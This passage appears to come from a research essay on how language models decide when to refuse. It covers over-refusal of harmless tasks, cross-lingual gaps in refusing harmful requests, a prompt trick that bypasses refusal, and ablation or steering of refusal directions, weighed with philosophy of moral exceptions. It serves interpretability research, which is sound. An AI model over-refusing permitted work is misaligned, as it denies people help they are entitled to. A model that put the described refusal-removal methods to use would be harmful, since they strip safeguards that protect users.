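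The researchers computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting Llama's average activation on harmless requests it answered from its average activation on harmless requests it refused. At layer 17, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The over-refusal direction also varied from task to task. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests lowered over-refusals from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. A task-aware intervention eliminated over-refusals, and Llama still refused 30% of harmful requests.

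The evidence for separate directions is thinner than it first appears. All 48 over-refusals in the original Llama data came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues later extended the study to twelve tasks and two more models, and calculated how much of each set of directions a single best direction could capture:

| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
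| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Over-refusals differ much from refusals of harmful requests only in Llama. In this comparison, the similarity between the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, so the figure of 0.41 describes one model on one set of prompts.

Even in Llama, the patchwork may consist only of errors. Suppose a model misses some consents because it can't follow legal language, and some emergencies because it takes "collapsed" to describe a building. The difference between its failures and successes would then vary by family of exception, even though consent and emergency could act through the same component whenever the model recognises them. Over-refusal directions describe how exceptions fail, so variation among them doesn't show that the model relies on a fixed list when exceptions succeed.

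To study the successes, a researcher could pair alarming sentences that Llama translates with direct requests for the same dangerous information, which it refuses. She could then find the component responsible for the difference and remove it while the model judges the tone of similar sentences. If the model then refuses, the two tasks share an exception mechanism despite their different errors. If it doesn't, and the component has no backup, the case for a patchwork of exceptions is much stronger.

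Maskey and colleagues copied the outputs of single attention heads from prompts that Llama answered into prompts that it refused. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. The researchers suggest that many components contribute to the decision to refuse, but they didn't test whether a head that matters for one task also matters for another.

Uneven behaviour can also arise after a stage that all cases share. Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. The language works like a false exception, since asking in Tamil, for example, gives a model no reason to answer a harmful request. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies this problem in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It also reports that a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with 7% of harmful requests in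 English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages.

Sarvam represents harm in much the same way in every language tested. At layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those of the Indian languages. The change that produces a refusal occurs mostly in later layers and is almost at right angles to the harm direction. The model sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The sets of experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages overlapped by 0.43 at layer 11 (1 means identical sets), but only by 0.03 at the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all the languages and that the gap between languages arises in later layers.

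Their measurements would also fit a model that detects harm too weakly in the other languages to trigger a refusal. The harm directions point the same way across languages, but the English one is much longer (37.4, against 22 to 25 for the others). If the signal is too weak, adding more of the harm direction should produce refusals. When they did this while the model wrote its answers in the Indian languages, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length.

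The held-out test has the same ambiguity. If a model treats Mr Hale's memoir as an exception in English but not in Tamil, a researcher who counts only answers would record the exception as missing in Tamil. She should also compare the exception component's activation in the two languages. If the activation is equally strong in both, the model has detected the exception in Tamil but a later stage has not acted on it. If it is weaker in Tamil, she can raise it to its English level and see whether the model then discloses the diagnosis.

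## Measuring what remains of the default after an exception

Suppose a doctor warns a bus company that one of its drivers has an illness that could make him black out at the wheel. Most people would think she was right but would still expect her to feel some unease about revealing what he told her in confidence. If he had signed a release, she would have no reason for unease. A model may disclose the diagnosis in both cases, so we can't tell from its answers whether the default of confidentiality still weighed against disclosure. Philosophers disagree about what the doctor's unease shows, and similar doubts apply to any trace of the default that a researcher finds in a model.

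### What an outweighed duty leaves behind

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross considers someone who justifiably breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress. He thinks she feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and recognises a duty to make it up somehow to the person she let down. Both reactions make sense on his view because she still had a prima facie duty to keep her word.

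Ross compares this duty to gravity. A body attracted by another tends to move towards it, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. He limits the comparison because gravity is a causal influence, whereas a lie's tendency to be wrong is more like a relation between the properties of a geometrical figure. Residual pressure in a network is causal, like gravity, so finding it would show that the default still affects the computation, but not that a duty in Ross's sense still holds.

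Bernard Williams made the moral remainder central to his paper "Ethical Consistency" (1965). Bagnoli reports his complaint that ethical theories can't account for regret because they "eliminate from the scene" the ought that the agent did not act on. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. If Agamemnon ought to spare her and also ought to launch the fleet, a standard rule of logic called agglomeration implies that he ought to do both, which is impossible. Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* reports that Williams rejected agglomeration altogether, and proposes keeping it wherever the agent can do both things. Networks don't have this problem because two opposite influences can be added together.

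The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes how some philosophers use such feelings to argue for a stronger conclusion than Ross's. Sartre's student must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. They argue that he will feel guilty whichever he chooses, and that his guilt will be appropriate. Since guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, they conclude that he does wrong either way.

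Opponents reply that the student should certainly feel something, but that it may be regret, which doesn't require wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg to save his life, without enough anaesthetic, will intensely regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Calling the student's feeling guilt assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Making amends is also weak evidence. In an example from Simon Blackburn, a coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team may still encourage Belinda and give her some tips, although the coach faced no moral conflict.

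The point about regret also weakens the inference from compunction to a surviving duty. The doctor might be sorry that Mr Hale will lose his job even if the danger to his passengers had completely cancelled her duty of confidentiality. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, similarly objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

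*Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) explains compunction in a way that applies easily to neural networks. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his baggage and lying to the border guards about its contents. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty anyway because he was brought up not to lie. Lie detectors depend on such reactions. Hare is glad to have these reactions and thinks he would be morally worse without them. People need simple principles that work under stress, when they have no time to think and are good at inventing excuses. A principle trained in that firmly will still cause discomfort when someone rightly breaks it.

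Training on many thousands of refusals could produce residual pressure to refuse in the same way. This pressure might be useful, for instance by making weak excuses less likely to succeed. But it would result from how the model learned the rule, and it could be present whether or not the rule still gave a reason to refuse.

### Why a disabled default should leave nothing

A promise can lapse without being broken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, but before then Peter catches an illness that will prevent him from ever using the violin again. Ross held that such a promise is null and void, because both men took it for granted that it wouldn't apply in those circumstances, so Chuck doesn't owe Peter a string. Chuck may be very sorry about the illness, but he would be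 just as sorry if he had promised nothing.

Mr Hale's signed release should work the same way, so a model that handled consent correctly would have no remaining pressure to refuse. Finding none is therefore not evidence against a moral principle. If pressure remains after a valid release, Hare's explanation fits better than Ross's, because the pressure has continued after the reason for it is gone.

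Finding that pressure remained after the danger to passengers but not after consent would be more informative. A network could produce that pattern without understanding either exception, but one that had only learned to be reluctant about medical records would probably show pressure in both cases.

### Sensitivity, pressure and hedging

When a model complies in a permitted case, its activations may still represent the request as harmful or private, part of its computation may still raise the log-odds of refusal, and its answer may include warnings. Only the second of these effects, the push towards refusal, is residual pressure.

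A model can detect that a request is harmful without that signal making it refuse. This may be what happened when Zhao and colleagues found models accepting harmful requests. Similarly, Mr Hale's doctor still knows that his records are medical after he has signed the release, and she would be a worse doctor if she forgot.

A model may hedge when it discloses private information, for example by writing, "He has epilepsy, but please treat this as confidential." An AI judge following the rubric in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) would count this as compliance, because the model expresses concern but still provides what the user asked for. That verdict is correct about whether the model refused, but it doesn't explain the warning. The warning may come from residual pressure from the default, or the model may have learned to add it whenever it discusses health. It may also be good advice,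 since asking an employer to tell only the people who need to know resembles Ross's duty to make amends to the person whose confidence one has broken.

A measurement of refusal log-odds depends on the first words of the reply, so hedging can distort it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for opening refusal phrases with judgments of the whole answer. For GPT-5 mini, the search found refusals on 32.8% of prompts and the judges found them on 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because that model tends to open its refusals conversationally. In a model with GPT-5 mini's habit, removing the default signal might only make the opening less apologetic, but the fall in log-odds would look like residual pressure from the default.

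The same study found that some refusals come from outside the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless requests, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. A researcher who studies a commercial system only through its answers could mistake the classifier's blocks for the model's refusals.

### Three ways to measure residual pressure

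The table gives the result each measurement should produce in the toy network, whose default adds 6 to the refusal log-odds. The outweighing exception, represented by danger to passengers, subtracts 5, and the disabling exception, represented by consent, cancels the 6.

| Measurement in a permitted case | Outweighing | Disabling | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the refusal direction, compared with a neutral request that contains the same exception | 6 higher | No difference | The same comparison along other directions |
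| Change in refusal log-odds when the default signal is removed | −6 | 0 | The same removal in an ordinary case |
| Smallest push that restores refusal, before and after the default signal is removed | 2, then 8 | 3, then 3 | A random push of the same length |

The first measurement is the easiest because it only requires recording activations. Just before the reply to a permitted request, the researcher computes the dot product of the activation and the refusal direction, h·r, then subtracts the same quantity for a matched neutral request.

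The choice of neutral request matters because the refusal direction may carry only the sum of the default's push and the exception's. That sum is 1 when danger outweighs confidentiality and 0 for a soup recipe, so comparing the two would give a difference of only 1, although the residual pressure is 6. She should instead keep the sentence about the danger to passengers and ask which bus Mr Hale drives. The neutral sum is then −5, and the difference is 1 − (−5) = 6. This works only if the exception signal appears even when nobody asks for anything confidential. If it doesn't, the neutral sum is 0 again and the measurement underestimates the pressure.

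A difference along the refusal direction may also reflect the style of the model's response. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along distinct refusal directions produced the same refusal rate but different styles of refusal. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with several refusal directions and with unrelated directions that vary about as much across prompts. Even a clear difference shows only that the signal is present. To test whether the signal affects the output, she has to subtract the measured difference and see whether the log-odds fall.

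Removing the default signal is the measurement that most closely follows the definition of residual pressure. It needs two controls: removing the same signal in an ordinary case, and removing an unrelated component of equal size in the permitted case.

For models that write out their reasoning, the measurement must also account for that text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such models under two conditions, one with their reasoning held fixed and one in which they could rewrite it. The fixed reasoning partly counteracted the steering. Reasoning written while a model was steered and complying also influenced the final answer after the steering stopped. Refusal in these models therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning.

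Suppose a model has written, "Mr Hale has a right to privacy, but his passengers could die." If the researcher removes the default signal only while the model writes its answer, the words about privacy remain in the text, and later layers can read them. She should measure the shift once with this reasoning fixed and once with the signal removed from the start, so that the model writes new reasoning without it. As a comparison, she also needs to let the model rewrite its reasoning with nothing removed, since two runs can differ by chance.

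The third measurement is the smallest amount of the refusal direction that a researcher must add to make the model refuse half the time. *EmoRSS* (2026) found that refusals increase progressively with the strength of a push along a refusal subspace, so it should be possible to find this amount.

The size of the push needed to restore refusal measures only how far the log-odds are below zero, so a small push can be enough even without residual pressure from the default. In the toy network, restoring refusal takes a push of 2 after an outweighing exception and 3 after a disabling one. If the outweighing exception subtracted 6, the push would be 3 in both cases, the same as the push needed to make the network refuse a request for a soup recipe.

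The researcher can correct this by finding the smallest push twice, once with the default signal present and once with it removed. If the exception outweighs the default, removing the signal raises the required push from 2 to 8, and the increase of 6 is the residual pressure. If the exception disables the default, the required push stays at 3.

This method is slower than reading log-odds, but it lets her judge complete answers. It also works when refusals are very rare. If a model's log-odds of refusing are −6, removing residual pressure of 6 lowers its refusal rate from 0.25% to 0.0006%, which nobody could detect by counting answers. The increase in the required push, from 6 to 12, would be easy to see, provided the push still adds linearly at that strength.

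She should compare these pushes only within one model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to requests that models normally accept. Refusals rose sharply in the Llama models, moderately in the Qwen models and less in the Gemma models. The study also used separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and those due to safety, and these affected the reasons the models gave. If a push makes a model say it doesn't know Mr Hale's diagnosis, it has made the model decline without restoring confidentiality as the reason.

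### A model told not to use a word

The closest worked case, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), is not about morality. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, such as "The capital of France is ___". Each prompt appeared once on its own and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. The tendency to say "Paris" corresponds to the default, and the instruction corresponds to the exception. After releasing the first version in January 2026, Rana found errors in it, including a patching method that let earlier interventions contaminate later ones, and reran every experiment. The figures here come from the corrected version.

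Rana defines semantic pressure as the probability the model gives the expected word when no instruction forbids it. With the instruction, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when semantic pressure was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

A contest that the stronger side wins more often could explain this trend, but an unreliable switch could produce much the same one. Suppose the instruction completely blocked the word 54% of the time and had no effect otherwise. The model would then use the word about 14% of the time at a pressure of 0.3 and 23% at 0.5, close to the observed rates of 14% and 21% in the bins around those values. The fit is worse at 0.7, where the switch would give a rate of 32% and the observed rate was 22%.

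The individual failures are better evidence against a simple switch. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 prompts:

| Effect of the instruction | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 | 249 | 39.9% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 205 | 32.9% |
| Raised it | 170 | 27.2% |

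In the first row, the instruction made the word less likely, but the model still produced it. An all-or-nothing switch wouldn't produce this partial suppression. The 39.9% share may be too low, because Rana measured suppression in probabilities. An instruction that lowers a word's probability from 0.999 to 0.95 reduces its log-odds by about 4, which is a large effect, but that case would be counted in the second row.

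We have to look for residual pressure in the cases where the instruction prevailed, so these failures are not examples of it. They correspond to a model that refuses to disclose Mr Hale's diagnosis even though his consent has lowered the refusal log-odds.

Rana estimated how much each layer's components directly raised or lowered the forbidden word's score. For prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the last layer made these contributions while the instruction was present:

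| | Feed-forward block | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 |

In the successes, the feed-forward block still promotes the forbidden word while attention suppresses it. This is roughly what residual pressure would look like, but the +9.7 does not measure that pressure. Only differences between words' scores affect the probabilities, and the block may have raised the scores of other words just as much. The forbidden word lost even though 9.7 is far larger than 1.2, which suggests that the block raised other words' scores too. A better measure would subtract the block's contribution to the word the model chose instead.

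The table also shows that successes and failures had nearly identical contributions without the instruction. With it, they differ by 2.7 in the feed-forward block and by only 0.4 in attention. This makes it doubtful that the feed-forward blocks simply supply the tendency and attention supplies the opposition. The instruction seems to change the push towards the word as well as opposing it, which would make this a mix of disabling and outweighing.

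Rana also took the model's state from the plain prompt and patched it into the run with the instruction, at the position where the answer begins. In successes, patching after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average. That result was guaranteed, because the model computes its next word from this state alone. But patching after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the two remaining layers must have suppressed the word again. This agrees with Rana's layer-by-layer estimates, in which the word's probability climbs until about layer 25 and then falls.

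However, restoring the state from the plain prompt removes the effect of the exception, and the default's verdict should then return under every design in the toy network. To measure residual pressure, Rana would have had to remove the push towards the word in a successful case and check whether the word's log-odds fell even further, but the study doesn't include that experiment.

### What carries over to moral defaults

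The study's design would transfer well. A researcher could run matched requests with and without an exception, measure the default's strength beforehand, and trace where the two runs diverge. She should also compare base rates, as Rana does. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures. Any proposed sign of residual pressure needs a similar comparison with requests that never involved the default.

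In more than a quarter of Rana's failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely, perhaps because it named the word. Messages about consent might have a similar problem. "Mr Hale agrees to the release of his epilepsy diagnosis" supplies the exception, but it also names the information that the default protects, which might strengthen the default signal. Comparing it with "Mr Hale agrees to the release" would show whether naming the diagnosis has this effect.

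The conclusions about mechanism transfer much less well to moral exceptions. The model tends to say "Paris" because it is the most likely answer, and no one has a moral claim to that answer. The instruction also forbids something the model would otherwise do, whereas consent permits something it would otherwise refuse. Models learn to obey instructions and to accept moral exceptions from different examples, and they may use different components for each. The evidence also comes from one-word answers by a single seven-billion-parameter model.

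### The missing measurement

A limited search found no study that measures residual pressure in legitimately permitted cases. Experiments on models tricked into complying can't fill this gap. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 selected cases in which a model refused a proposition stated plainly, but not when the prompt first questioned the proposition and then affirmed it. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations back into the second run restored refusal in 12 of them. This replaced what the second run lacked, whereas residual pressure is a push still present in that run. Restoring everything an exception changed would bring back refusal even if the exception had disabled the default, so the result doesn't show whether any pressure remained.

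A tricked model also hasn't been given a real exception. Questioning a proposition and then affirming it gives no reason to set a rule aside, so the original reason to refuse is as strong as before. If a push towards refusal persists, the trick may simply have worked imperfectly. A lie about consent is different, because a model that can't check the claim may process it just as it would a true one. An experiment on the mechanism can use a false claim, provided it would be a good reason to set the rule aside if it were true.

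## Combining the results, and what they cannot settle

No single test identifies a network's design, so a researcher has to judge how strongly the combined results favour one design over another.

### Three invented profiles

The table describes three invented models. The familiar exceptions are consent and emergency, the held-out exceptions involve published information, and the false exceptions are worded like real ones. The researcher removes the default signal from familiar permitted cases and, as a control, removes a random component of the same size.

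| Measurement | Open-ended reach | Fixed list that outweighs | Moved by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar exceptions permitted | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Shift in refusal log-odds, default signal removed | −3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Shift in refusal log-odds, random component removed | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Held-out exceptions permitted | 71% | 15% | 74% |
| False exceptions permitted | 12% | 12% | 68% |

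The top three rows are identical, so they can't help us judge reach, but they do provide evidence about override mode. Removing the default signal lowers the refusal log-odds far more than the random removal does, so the signal was still making refusal more likely when these models complied. Repeating the removal in ordinary cases would show whether the exception had also weakened the signal.

The last two rows distinguish the models only when we compare the rows with each other. If we convert the rates to log-odds, treating all messages of a type as having the same log-odds, real exceptions lower the refusal log-odds by 2.9 more than false ones in the open-ended model, but by only 0.3 more in each of the other two. With 100 messages of each type, the other two models' gaps of 3 and 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

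Each profile still has a rival explanation. The first model may have a longer list that happens to cover publication, the second may lack the information about memoirs that would show why one matters, and the third may respond to any extra sentence, relevant or not.

### How far one result should move us

The strength of a result depends on how much more probable it is under one design than under another. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

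> new odds = old odds × P(result if reach is open-ended) / P(result if reach is fixed)

Suppose the researcher thinks the two kinds of reach are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. She finds a large gap between held-out and false exceptions, a result with probability 0.8 if reach is open-ended and 0.2 if it is fixed. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so her odds become 4 to 1 and her probability of open-ended reach rises from 50% to 80%. If she had started at 10%, the same result would have raised her probability only to 31%.

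She should estimate the figures 0.8 and 0.2 rather than guess them. She can do this by running the test on systems whose structure she knows and counting how often each kind of system produces the result.

A result can be informative about reach but not about override mode. If she starts with 25% on each of the four designs, the same gap raises both open-ended designs to 40% and lowers both fixed ones to 10%, but her probability of outweighing stays at 50%.

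### Tests that share their prompts

A second result of the same strength, if independent of the first, would raise the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. Five such results in total would give odds of 1,024:1. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that, once we know the network's design, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the next. That assumption is usually false for tests that use the same prompts.

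Suppose every real publication message contains the words "described his illness", and no false one does. A fixed-list network with that phrase on its list will pass the behavioural test. Because of the same accident of wording, patching activations from these messages will also show publication acting through the exception component, as it would in a network with open-ended reach.

The correct calculation uses the probability of the second result given the first:

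> P(both results | design) = P(first | design) × P(second | first, design)

Once the first result has occurred, the second might have probability 0.95 under open-ended reach and, because of the shared wording, 0.8 under fixed reach. The second result would then multiply the odds of open-ended reach by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, raising her probability from 80% to 83% rather than to 94%.

New prompts remove this problem, but the experiments may still share a method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues, who found that common ablation-based scores for circuits change a lot with seemingly insignificant choices by the researcher. It varies seven such choices and concludes that circuit-level evidence does not hold up across them. If two experiments replace missing activations with the same average, that average may therefore be why they agree. A behavioural test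 on one set of messages and a patching test on another, with a different replacement method, come closer to justifying full multiplication of their results.

### Whether "open-ended" only means "large"

Even perfect results would face general objections. One can defeat the whole inquiry if researchers place no limit on how they match a network to a design. The others narrow what researchers can conclude from a successful study.

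Every finite network computes a fixed function, so a critic may conclude that "open-ended" can only mean "large", and that the model with open-ended reach is a gated classifier whose full list nobody has read.

The trouble with this argument is that two networks can compute the same function in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small networks of noisy units, one with loops and the other a simple chain. Both compute parity, meaning whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. At a fixed delay after the input, their outputs have exactly the same probabilities, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Yet their integrated information, a measure of how strongly a system's parts depend on one another as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the network with loops and 0 for the chain. But recording a single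 internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

The earlier comparison between a calculator and a printed table of sums shows what such a difference could mean for exceptions. The table needs a million entries to cover all pairs of numbers up to 999, while column addition gives the same answers with one small table of digit sums, used again for each column. Erasing one entry from the large table makes one sum wrong, but erasing 7 + 8 from the small table affects every sum that adds those digits in the same column. Extending the range to four digits requires a hundred times as many entries in the large table, but only one more column in column addition.

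If a network works out what confidentiality protects, removing the component responsible should disrupt how it handles many families of exceptions at once, including families the researcher did not use to find that component. Removing a gate shared by all the cues would have the same effect, so she still needs the false exceptions to tell the two apart.

The critic is right that every network has a limit on the length of its input, so no network handles every exception. The critic is also right that there are methods between the two tables, such as a table of sums for pairs of digits, and a network's list of exceptions could likewise have fairly general entries. A researcher should therefore claim open-ended reach only over a stated range of cases and treat it as a matter of degree. That claim is weaker than "the model recognises any good reason", but it would still be false of a gated classifier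 with a short list.

### Several mechanisms for one network

Looking inside a network may not yield a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps, so it seems that examining the network should reveal which one it uses.

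They tried two strategies. In one, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

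Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so the problem may be less severe in models that learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

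Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but the evidence so far suggests that the problem persists in these models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A study of refusal should therefore include requests on which the model is confident, as well as borderline ones where an exception barely wins.

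Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two minimal explanations that are mirror images, so neither is simpler than the other.

A researcher often doesn't need to know which wiring diagram is correct, though. If a hundred diagrams fit a model, and in all of them the default still pushes towards refusal after Mr Hale consents, she can report residual pressure without choosing a diagram. But if consent outweighs the default in some diagrams and disables it in others, she has to report the override mode as unresolved.

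He and colleagues give this reply a precise form. They consider a claim about a mechanism, such as "a set of at most two attention heads carries the answer", and ask how different the experiment's results would be under the nearest mechanism that makes the claim false. They call the difference D*, the information per trial that separates the two under the best choice of experiments. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to confirm the true claim, and wrongly asserts a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

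> log(1/α) / D*

trials. For a 5% error rate, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. Claims close to a threshold are expensive, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost.

They then registered claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted the resources needed to certify each one. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and 89% required resources within the predicted range. These claims concerned which components suffice for a task, not whether exceptions outweigh defaults. But "removing the default signal lowers the refusal log-odds by more than 1" is the same kind of one-sided statement. This kind of non-identifiability limits the inquiry to claims shared by every surviving explanation.

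### Maps that can fit any design

The more dangerous version concerns the mapping between a network and a design. To claim that a language model implements the toy network, a researcher has to specify which of the model's activations count as D and which as E. Philosophers have long worried that, with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer by requiring the map to respect causes as well as states. If τ translates the network's states into the design's, and ω translates interventions, then for every permitted intervention i

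> τ(result of i in the network) = result of ω(i) in the design

Changing the network and then translating the outcome into the design's terms must give the same result as translating the change first and making it in the design. Interchange interventions test this requirement.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the requirement is trivially met if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They show that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under interventions built from activations that real inputs produce. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

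Their experiments went further than the theorem. The models had to complete sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm being tested first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible learned map, it fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly, although such models can't do the task at all, so the map had evidently supplied the computation that the researchers were looking for.

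This result means that no study relying on an unrestricted map is evidence for either mechanism. With such a map, a researcher could appear to find both a moral default and a gated classifier in the same network with random weights.

In the same paper, Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names that had not appeared in its training data, and it mostly failed. Maps restricted to linear functions came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. So a researcher should choose the kind of map before looking at the results, test it on new patients and new exceptions, and try it on an untrained copy of the network. Most of the refusal experiments used single directions, which are too simple to compute much themselves but may miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Linear maps can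 also mislead, since some of them scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

Even with simple maps, researchers can choose between different sets of variables. Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that translate exactly into each other, although their intermediate steps differ. The toy network can also be described in two ways. In a permitted case, the natural variables are the default's push of 6 and the exception's counter-push of 5, but we could instead use the default's push, 6, and the net push, 1. If a researcher sets the default's push to zero while holding the net push at 1, the log-odds stay at −2, and she may conclude that the exception disabled the default. She can catch this mistake by running the same check in the ordinary case, where the net push is 6. Setting the default's push to zero while holding the net push fixed leaves the log-odds at +3, so the refusal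 never depended on the signal she removed.

### Damage without separate modules

Some researchers infer separate mechanisms from patterns of damage. Suppose removing one component makes a language model reject consent as an exception but still accept emergencies, and removing another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation, and they traditionally took it to show that a brain has separate modules for two tasks. By the same reasoning, one might conclude that the model stores its exceptions as separate entries on a list.

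The best-known dispute about this inference concerns the English past tense, which is also a rule with exceptions. Most verbs add "-ed" (look, looked), but others are irregular (sing, sang). *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury* (Joanisse and Seidenberg, 1999) explains that some patients have more trouble with irregular forms such as "took", and others with the past tense of invented verbs, such as "wugged". Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman attribute the two impairments to damage in two systems, a mental dictionary for irregular verbs and a grammatical rule for regular ones. Joanisse and Seidenberg built a neural network model as an alternative, and McClelland and Patterson argue that the evidence favours a single system.

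Brain scans have not settled whether separate systems handle regular and irregular past tenses. *Fronto-temporal brain systems supporting spoken language comprehension* links irregular past tenses to a distinct set of left parietal regions, which fits the two-system view. But Westermann and Jones (2021), in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, point out that the scans conflict. In one study, Broca's area responded selectively to regular verbs, and in another it responded equally to both kinds, yet both sets of researchers claimed support for two systems. Westermann and Jones trained a network whose structure grew as it learned. Different parts of it responded differently to regular and irregular verbs, but this was caused by how common the verbs were, how complex they sounded and how they related to other verbs, not by regularity itself.

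Results from damaging a network can mislead in similar ways. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a model of reading at two sites. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, damage to the connections from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to a later "clean-up" stage mainly impaired concrete ones. But both sites helped process both kinds of word, to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call such sites modules.

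Bullinaria's own simulations used one shared layer of 100 hidden units, trained on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavier damage mostly irregular ones. With carefully chosen amounts of two kinds of damage, the network could produce a full double dissociation even though it had no separate parts for the two kinds of item. Smaller networks can produce one by accident, because single neurons contribute so much that each behaves like a module.

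Refusal rates can make damage to a shared component look like the removal of the entry for consent alone. Suppose consent and emergency act through one component, and the log-odds of refusal are −1 in consent cases and −5 in emergencies. Damage that raises both by 3 gives +2 and −2, so the model now refuses 88% of the consent cases but only 12% of the emergencies. Matching the cases on their log-odds before the damage, and varying the amount of damage, would reveal the shared component.

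Damage can still be informative. The psychologist Nick Chater accepts that a double dissociation can't establish modules, but notes that even a single dissociation can rule out whole classes of model that can't reproduce it. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models on 46 tasks, removing neurons selected for language tasks introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning. Removing neurons selected for physical reasoning impaired reasoning but largely preserved grammar. However, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) isolated circuits for distinct language functions and still found the resulting impairments highly entangled.

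*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the effects of damage as a stress test of the model's behaviour, not as a record of what a component normally does. On that reading, the objection means that we can't infer a list of separate exceptions from a double dissociation. It doesn't affect the held-out test or the measurement of residual pressure, since neither depends on that inference.

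### Which rule the model follows

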